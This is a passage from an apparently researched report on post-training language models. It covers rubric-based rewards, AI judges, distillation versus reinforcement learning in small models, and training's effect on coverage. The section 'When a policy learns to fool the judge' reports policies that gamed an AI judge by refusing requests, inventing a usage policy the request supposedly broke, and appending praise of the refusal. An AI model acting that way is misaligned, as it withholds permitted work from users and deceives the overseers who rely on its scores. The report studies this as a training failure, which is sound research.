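|---|---|---|---|
| An exact answer | Contest mathematics | A program compares answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| A reference answer in free wording | A diagnosis, a short science question | An AI judge compares the response with the reference | Good answers that differ from the reference |
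| Written criteria | Medical advice, a legal memo, a summary | An AI judge marks each criterion | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Taste alone | Fiction, humour, tone | A preference reward | Differences between readers |

Many tasks belong in more than one row. A program can count the words in a summary and a judge can compare its facts with the original, but readers may still disagree about what the summary should emphasise. In medical advice, a dose is much easier to check than the tone used to deliver bad news.

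Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning that covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three types of reward. Rules checked whether responses used the right format and followed some instructions. Where a reference answer existed, the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response against it, to avoid rejecting correct answers because of their wording. For open-ended requests, the developers used a reward model trained on human preferences.

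Rubric rewards suit tasks that neither a reference answer nor a preference reward covers well. They can also supplement an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt, usually with a weight for each. Experts can write the criteria. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations. A language model can also write criteria, at far lower cost. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a question and a reference answer and had them write 7 to 20 criteria. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common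 error to avoid.

During training, an AI judge reads the prompt, the response and the criteria, and decides whether the response meets each criterion. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

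One question in their medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated dose for a full correction is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is about 150 mEq for safety. The table applies three criteria from the question's rubric to three invented responses.

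| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.7/2.0 = 0.85** | **1.0/2.0 = 0.50** | **1.0/2.0 = 0.50** |

If these three responses formed a GRPO group, A would get an advantage of +1.41, and B and C would each get −0.71. Training would therefore discourage a response that gives the right dose without an explanation as strongly as one that gives the wrong dose with a good explanation. A weighted sum lets minor criteria make up for a serious error. Developers can prevent this by giving zero reward to any response that fails an essential criterion.

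Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall and needs no hand-set weights, but it doesn't record which criteria a response failed.

### Rubrics for medical advice

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medical advice by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluating it on 1,000 others. Every method in the table below except SFT used GRPO.

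| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into criteria added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer did about as well as a judge that saw the answer. The exact weights on the criteria mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Generic criteria, such as conciseness, worked worse than criteria written for each prompt.

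HealthBench somewhat favours rubric training because it scores responses with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy could score higher by learning what that judge tends to reward. But rubric training also beat training on the judge's scores without rubrics by up to a relative 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. The experiment did not include a preference reward model, so it cannot show whether rubrics are better than RLHF for medical advice.

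### How accurate the judge must be

A good rubric is of little use if the judge applies it badly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's accuracy affects the result of training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, and also trained the largest on legal and financial rubrics. Twelve AI models served as judges during training.

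The researchers used reference judgments from three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to measure the training judges' accuracy and to score the trained policies. Any two of these models agreed 84 to 91 percent of the time on medical criteria, so even their judgments are an imperfect standard. The table shows results on HealthBench's hard questions, where the highest score is 1.

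| Training judge | Judge's accuracy | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

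The results do not show that any minimum judge accuracy guarantees successful training. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, a judge with 65 percent accuracy worked about as well as one with 81 percent. The least accurate judge improved that policy but left both smaller ones worse than before training. The smallest policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

Training with Qwen3-8B as the judge left all three policies below their starting scores, even though the judge was moderately accurate. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause. A model judging its own output cannot fully explain the decline, because the two smaller policies' scores also fell.

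Accuracy predicts so little partly because some errors don't affect training. If a judge wrongly credits every response in a GRPO group with meeting the same criterion, its accuracy falls but the advantages don't change. Simple accuracy also gives errors on optional and essential criteria equal weight.

On a sample of medical tasks, marking 1,000 responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across the medical, legal and financial tests, policies trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average one percentage point below the best policy in each comparison. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and trained no policy with a reference judge. The results are a good reason to try a cheap judge, but a developer would still have to test it in a training run.

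Responses grew longer even with rubrics. In the legal and financial runs, average length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end, 35 to 96 percent of responses reached the limit. A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so some of this growth may be useful detail and some may be padding. Plesner and colleagues did not separate the two.

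### When a policy learns to fool the judge

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is also a poor predictor of how it will handle the new responses that training produces. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models as judges to imitate scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others gave only a score. On fixed responses, the two kinds of judge matched gpt-oss-120b's scores almost equally well.

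Policies trained with the score-only judges showed ordinary overoptimization, and rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by deceiving it. These policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment that praised the refusal.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the default judge, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90 percent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above several much stronger models without writing better stories. A high score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence of good writing unless people have also read the responses.

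### Comparing the signals on the same task

No published experiment appears to compare a preference reward, a rubric and a teacher's outputs by training one base model on the same fiction or advice task. The closest test concerns general instruction following. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real users' requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the teacher for SFT, wrote the checklists and judged the responses, with help from programs where a criterion could be checked exactly. The paper used DPO with the checklists and with two existing preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

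| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 69.9 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| DPO, same judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a response meets stated requirements, and checklists did best on both. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole responses to more general requests, and the Skywork reward model did best on those. Each signal did best on the tests that judge responses in a similar way. AlpacaEval scores already correct for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain all of Skywork's lead.

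Checklists improved the judge, since the same model without them produced little or no gain. The poor result for SFT is harder to interpret. SFT had no rejected responses to learn from, and the experiment did not include on-policy distillation. The student had also been through post-training before, so copying another model's responses may have disturbed its existing skills.

For writing itself, the evidence is more limited. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares an untrained model, SFT without rubrics, and training with two kinds of rubric on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. When a model wrote the whole rubric in one step, SFT with the rubric scored slightly lower than SFT without it. When criteria were collected and then merged, the score rose. Reinforcement learning raised the scores for both kinds of rubric, but the comparison did not include a preference reward.

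AI judges are also much less reliable on matters of taste than on medical criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Claude Opus 4 picked the preferred text from pairs of writing samples 66 percent of the time for functional writing, 60 percent for fiction and 54 percent for humour. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A judge trained to use rubrics reached 68, 61 and 61 percent.

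Training a student model to imitate a teacher model needs no score, but the student can learn only the teacher's way of writing. *Flux-OPD* (2026) notes that ordinary on-policy distillation does not directly use feedback on the task. Developers can put such feedback or a set of criteria in the teacher's prompt, so the student learns to write as the teacher would with that information. A fixed prompt cannot adapt to the student's progress, but changing the prompt during a run can make the training target unstable.

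### Indirect evidence from released models

Released models offer a rougher comparison. The table combines results from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for models that reason before answering. An AI judge scores Creative Writing v3.

| Model | Main source of its post-training | AIME 2024 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and preferences | 79.8 | 85.5 |
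| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's text | 72.6 | 55.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on general tasks | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | 73.8 | 61.1 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored about 7 points below its teacher in mathematics but 30 points below it in creative writing. Qwen3-14B nearly matched Qwen3-32B, one of its possible teachers, in both areas with fewer than half as many parameters. A student can therefore do well in mathematics without acquiring its teacher's skill at writing, but distillation does not necessarily produce this gap.

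The table cannot show which difference in training mattered. Qwen3-14B had newer pretraining, different teachers and prompts, and on-policy distillation after training on its teachers' text. Its teachers had also been trained on a broad set of general tasks. Better pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B scored 82.4 in writing and comes from the same Qwen2.5 generation as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Model size also matters, since Qwen3-4B lost far more in writing than in mathematics.

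The scores are somewhat uncertain. The Qwen developers ran their own models on the writing tests with a setting that discourages repetition, and they do not report using it for the other models. An AI judge may also prefer certain styles. These factors alone probably don't explain a difference of 25 points, but a gap of one or two points between models means little.

### Do rubrics replace human judgment?

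Critics can argue that a rubric only moves human judgment to the people who write the criteria and the model that applies them, and in some systems it does. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for emotional support. Its developers trained it on preference pairs, rewarding it when its rubric scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The criteria are readable, but they are learned from the same kind of choices as a preference reward and can have the same biases.

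Poor criteria can make a judge worse. The judge in *C2* (2026) became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ready-made judges and generated rubrics both scored expert human writing too low relative to fluent model text, so training on such scores would teach a policy to write worse.

Criteria can also leave out much of what experts notice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 67 percent of the time. Rubric scores ranked the higher-level document first only 54 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. A rubric assessment took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison. On about three quarters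 of the individual criteria, documents from different levels received the same mark.

But the better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advantage over chance in the lawyers' preferences was associated with length. If that association reflects bias, much of the preferences' lead over rubrics disappears. In legal work, though, extra length can reflect more careful analysis. Yang and colleagues did not train any models, so their results concern the quality of the judgments, not of policies trained on them.

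The main reply to the critics is that people can read and correct written criteria much more easily than the parameters of a reward model. In the checklist experiments, some early policies wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct answer. With a preference reward, they would probably have needed to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

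In one of Gunjal and colleagues' published examples, a chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the model-written rubric rewards responses for explaining how immulcifiers work. A reader can spot this error and then correct it in seconds. But the medical dataset alone contains about 155,000 criteria, so people can realistically review only a sample.

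## Distillation and reinforcement learning in small models

The best training signal also depends on model size. Small models cost less to run, and organisations can keep them on their own machines. For models of roughly 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the best-supported approach is to distil from a strong teacher first and add reinforcement learning afterwards, if at all. The evidence for this is fairly good in mathematics and programming but thin elsewhere, and developers usually leave out the cost of training the teacher when they report savings.

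### Why reinforcement learning is harder at small sizes

A weak model's responses seldom pass a checker, so in many GRPO groups every response fails and the group provides no training signal. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. They trained the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Knights & Knaves, puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Most of the model's responses were invalid, and GRPO stayed below 20 percent accuracy. OPD from an 8-billion-parameter teacher reached 40.5 percent, because the teacher scores every token even when all the answers are wrong.

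Small models can also fail to benefit from long responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on pretrained models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

Factors other than size also affect how well reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek-AI applied about 10,000 steps of it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and the result scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's post-trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning models, so it cannot have learned from their solutions. Its specialised pretraining probably made correct answers common enough for the checker to be useful. However, a distilled model of the same size reached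 55.5 percent.

### Two methods from one checkpoint

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the most direct comparison. Alibaba's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text from larger Qwen3 models, then trained that checkpoint further with either reinforcement learning or OPD. Both runs used only mathematics and programming prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After OPD |
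|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| **Additional GPU hours** | | **17,920** | **1,800** |

OPD scored higher on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. It led by 7 to 10 points on the two AIME contests and in programming, but by only 2 points on the science questions, which were outside the training subjects.

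Because both runs started from the same checkpoint, the difference in their results must come from the second stage of training. But the report gives only one result per method and few details of the reinforcement learning run, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The teacher was either Qwen3-32B, which scores 81.4 percent on AIME 2024, or the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scores 85.7 percent. The student therefore finished at least 7 points below its teacher. Alibaba used distillation for all six of its smaller Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters.

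### Starting from a pretrained model

DeepSeek-AI compared the two approaches from an earlier starting point, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and another only with SFT on 800,000 samples, most of them from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | SFT on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
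| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The low AIME score for reinforcement learning probably isn't due to a badly tuned run, since DAPO's developers reached only 50 percent starting from the same pretrained model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DAPO's model slightly outperforms the distilled one on easier tests, where both kinds of model score above 90 percent.

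The copy trained with reinforcement learning could only build on solutions that the 32-billion-parameter model found by itself. The distilled copy instead learned from 800,000 samples, which passed on what a 671-billion-parameter model had learned through its own reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore recommends distillation as the economical way to improve small models, but adds that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

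### What the reported savings measure

Thinking Machines replicated the main Qwen3 result in the run described earlier, in which OPD on 77,000 prompts, applied after SFT, raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 60 to 70 percent on AIME 2024. The company reported that OPD used 9 to 30 times less compute than continuing SFT to an estimated 2 million prompts. It did not run the longer SFT, so it compared measured compute for OPD with projected compute for SFT. The table gives both in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

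| Stage | AIME 2024 | Running the teacher | Training the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Continuing SFT to 2 million prompts (estimated) | about 70% | 34 | 15 |
| OPD after the first 400,000 prompts | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the teacher's text already exists, continuing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes 15 units of compute and on-policy distillation (OPD) takes 1.66, or 9 times less. If the teacher still has to write the text, SFT takes 49 units, about 30 times as much as OPD. Measured in GPU hours, the company says OPD uses about 18 times less than SFT with existing text, because a teacher can score many finished responses in parallel.

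These ratios apply only to the last 10 points of improvement. The estimated SFT compute is four times that of the first 400,000 prompts, so it must cover only the additional 1.6 million. Including the first stage in both totals reduces the saving to a factor of about 3.4 if the training text already exists and 4.4 if it does not.

The SFT estimate is also uncertain. Thinking Machines notes that progress might stall before 2 million prompts, although other developers have taken 8-billion-parameter models past 70 percent with SFT. The comparison with reinforcement learning is even less direct, because the company took Alibaba's figure of 17,920 GPU hours and judged it roughly equal to the compute needed for SFT on 2 million prompts.

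The choice of teacher limits what the replication can show. Thinking Machines calculated costs for Qwen3-32B as the teacher but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's finished version of the base model used as the student. The experiment therefore recovered skills that Alibaba had already distilled into the same base model. A developer specialising an open model can do the same, but the result is weaker evidence about new base models that have no finished version.

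### Counting the cost of the teacher

These savings don't account for the cost of training the teacher. A developer who downloads an open teacher doesn't pay that cost, and a company that needs a large model anyway can spread it over several students. A developer who has to train a teacher for just one small model should count the full cost.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used OPD to distil the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had needed 70. Thinking Machines estimates that OPD used 50 to 100 times less compute. But reinforcement learning had to produce the teacher first, so the two stages together used more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

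The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which a student can then copy without repeating the search. SFT can also transfer a strategy found this way. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 82.0 percent on Knights & Knaves. SFT on only 1,000 of that model's responses brought the pretrained version to 78.8 percent.

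Developers can also reduce the computation needed for the teacher, which in ordinary OPD requires its own processors throughout training. *Lightning OPD* (2026) computes the teacher's scores once, before training. This cut GPU hours from 72 to 20 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 120 to 30 for an 8-billion-parameter model, with similar accuracy. However, the student has to train on text it wrote in advance, which no longer reflects its latest version.

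### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Distillation makes later reinforcement learning easier because the student already produces enough correct answers for a checker to reward. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied a simple version of GRPO to two distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same settings for both.

| Starting model | AIME 2024, before and after | Average of nine mathematics tests, before and after | Steps |
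|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.9 → 52.6 | 37.7 → 54.9 | 4,380 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 58.8 → 69.7 | 56.7 → 64.3 | 3,440 |

Each run by He and colleagues took about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 11,500 GPU hours. Other groups had trained in stages or adjusted settings along the way to keep small models stable. He and colleagues used neither technique, and accuracy still rose steadily. Adding a length penalty or a more forgiving checker could make the results worse, because the policy then explored less.

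He and colleagues argue that the teacher sets an upper limit on distillation, and that reinforcement learning can exceed it. Their first experiment does not test that limit, because DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of R1-Distill-1.5B, scores 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, far above the student's score both before and after reinforcement learning. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can add skill that SFT on a teacher's text did not pass on.

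Reinforcement learning also helps larger students. In the Qwen3 comparison, it added 12.6 points on AIME 2024 to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on its teachers' text. Skywork-7B, one of the teachers in the earlier OPD experiments, is another distilled model that its developers improved with reinforcement learning.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

Very strong teachers can be a poor match for small students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mixture of long and short solutions, or of solutions from larger and smaller teachers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a small amount of long reasoning data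 sharply reduced small students' accuracy.

Training on long solutions can still work for small models. After supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's text, DeepSeek-AI's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. The amount of data may explain this result. DeepSeek-AI used 800,000 examples, and a small model may need far more than a few thousand before it can complete a long solution.

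Some of the evidence for a harmful gap also lacks a baseline. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared distilled students with one another but not with the same models before distillation. One student can beat another even if distillation made both worse, so a developer choosing between teachers should include the undistilled student in the comparison.

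The gap can also weaken OPD. Park and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with 8-billion-parameter teachers. The scores for GRPO and OPD are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast the models learned as well as the final result.

| Model | 1.7B student, AIME 2024 | 0.6B student, Knights & Knaves |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.3 | 64.5 |
| Student before training | 10.0 | 5.0 |
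| Student with GRPO | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| Student with OPD | 29.8 | 20.2 |

OPD clearly helped the larger student more than GRPO did. It was no better than GRPO for the smaller student and left that student more than 40 points below its teacher.

### Reusing what a weaker model learned

Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model because it generates responses faster, so developers would like to train a small model this way and transfer the gain to a larger one. Ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) is unsuitable when the larger model is already better than the small one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied OPD to R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, using JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3 percent, as the teacher. The larger model's score fell to about 50 percent.

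Their method, Direct-OPD, transfers only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model. Let $\pi_0$ be the small model before reinforcement learning and $\pi_1$ the same model afterwards. The student writes a response, and each token earns the reward

$$\log \frac{\pi_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reward is positive if reinforcement learning made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. A KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student close to its own starting point, $\pi_S$. By the formula for the optimal policy, the target for whole responses is

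$$\pi^* \propto \pi_S \left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raises the small model's accuracy from 30 to 50 percent. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7/3. With $\alpha = 1$, a larger student that starts at 60 percent then has a target of about 78 percent, whereas ordinary OPD would pull it down to 50 percent.

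Feng and colleagues used the change from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B to train three students.

| Student | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

Training Qwen3-1.7B took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or 32 GPU hours. Another project, Polaris, reached a comparable score with at least 5,400 GPU hours of reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-1.7B. But the 32 hours exclude the roughly 11,500 spent training JustRL-1.5B. The transfer therefore takes very little compute per student only if someone has already trained JustRL-1.5B or if several students can share it.

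Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B, which took about 5,100 GPU hours, then transferred the resulting change to R1-Distill-7B. Running the same number of steps directly on R1-Distill-7B took about 10,200 GPU hours and gave lower accuracy on AIME 2025.

Direct-OPD has a weakness when the student writes text that is unlikely under both versions of the small model. The ratio between their probabilities can then be large without indicating a better answer. Longer training responses seem to make this worse. For Qwen3-1.7B, limiting training responses to 2,000 tokens gave an average AIME score of 48.8 percent after 40 steps, compared with 45.6 percent for a limit of 6,000. The best penalty strength also varied between models.

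In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher by adding the same kind of change to the scores that the student's original model gives each token. They then distil from the combination. Their student, Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, averaged 17.0 percent on four mathematics contests. Ordinary OPD from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning raised this to 46.5 percent. The combined teacher raised it to 51.8 percent, above the smaller model's own 48.8 percent. In programming, the student improved from 57.6 to 60.9 percent but stayed slightly below the smaller model.

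Park and colleagues retested both methods with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. On AIME 2024, averaged over five points in training, Direct-OPD scored 35.0 percent, GRPO 46.6 percent, and Yu and colleagues' method 53.0 percent. Park and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and kept the original papers' settings, so Direct-OPD might have done better with a different penalty.

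The method scored 66.9 percent. It computes the usual GRPO update from the checker's rewards, then increases the part along the small model's change by half, whether the update follows or opposes that change. The small model can therefore speed up learning without becoming the target. The method also helps when the teacher is larger than the student, and it raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's average on Knights & Knaves to 49.4 percent. But it needs groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, so it also stayed below 20 percent with Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

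### Preference tuning in small models

Preference tuning can make a small model more appealing to judges without improving every skill. In the checklist experiments described earlier, DPO with the Skywork reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on general requests by about 4 to 5 points but lowered its FollowBench score by about 2 points. Wang and colleagues also found serious overoptimization in policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, but did not establish whether larger policies would overoptimize less.

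The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives similar measurements for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's last stage of reinforcement learning combined a preference reward with rule-based rewards and scores against reference answers. The results below are for its reasoning mode.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.4 | 85.0 |
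| ToolUse (an internal test of using software tools) | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The gains were much larger than the losses, but they cannot all be attributed to the preference reward, because the other rewards trained instruction following and tool use. The developers suspect that training on many general tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted this to make the model more versatile. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models skipped this stage and learned from larger models that had gone through it.

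A small model can lose its assistant skills when developers train it on new material. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and tested its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
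| The 70/30 model after OPD | 41% | 83% |

The teacher for on-policy distillation (OPD) was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were ordinary chat requests. Developers who keep a copy of the earlier model can therefore restore most of the lost behaviour without collecting new preference data.

### Other model families and tasks

Nearly all the small models in these experiments are Qwen models or are derived from one. This matters most for the results on reinforcement learning, because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. There is better evidence that distillation works outside the Qwen family. DeepSeek-AI used the same 800,000 samples to train Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME 2024 (50.4 against 55.5 percent) but slightly higher on LiveCodeBench (39.6 against 37.6 percent). DeepSeek-AI did not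 train those Llama models with reinforcement learning, so the results cannot show whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better for Llama.

AIME is also a small test, with only 30 problems each year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Averaging many attempts reduces the effect of chance in a model's responses, but not in the choice of problems. If a model's success rate varies between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points, its score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two models usually has a smaller standard error than this when both are tested on the same problems. In the Qwen3 comparison, OPD also led on all five tests, so its advantage over that reinforcement learning run is more certain than the exact margin.

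Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning can be much smaller on other tasks, especially without a stronger teacher. Park and colleagues used teachers smaller than their students and compared average scores during training. In programming, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 38.5 percent with OPD and 35.8 percent with GRPO. On visual tasks that required tools, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 65.6 percent with OPD and 64.4 percent with GRPO. Mathematics scores are also a poor guide to writing ability, since the smallest of the released Qwen3 models compared earlier lost far more in writing than in mathematics.

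## What training does to the range of problems a model can solve

Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the share of problems it would solve at least once in many attempts. Researchers often call this share coverage and measure it with pass@k at a large $k$. RLVR often leaves coverage unchanged or slightly lower, and distillation can raise or lower it.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

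Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes a model's chance of solving each one as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 50% | 80% |
| Harder problem, one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| **Mean pass@1** | **26%** | **40%** |
| **Mean pass@100** | **93%** | **55%** |

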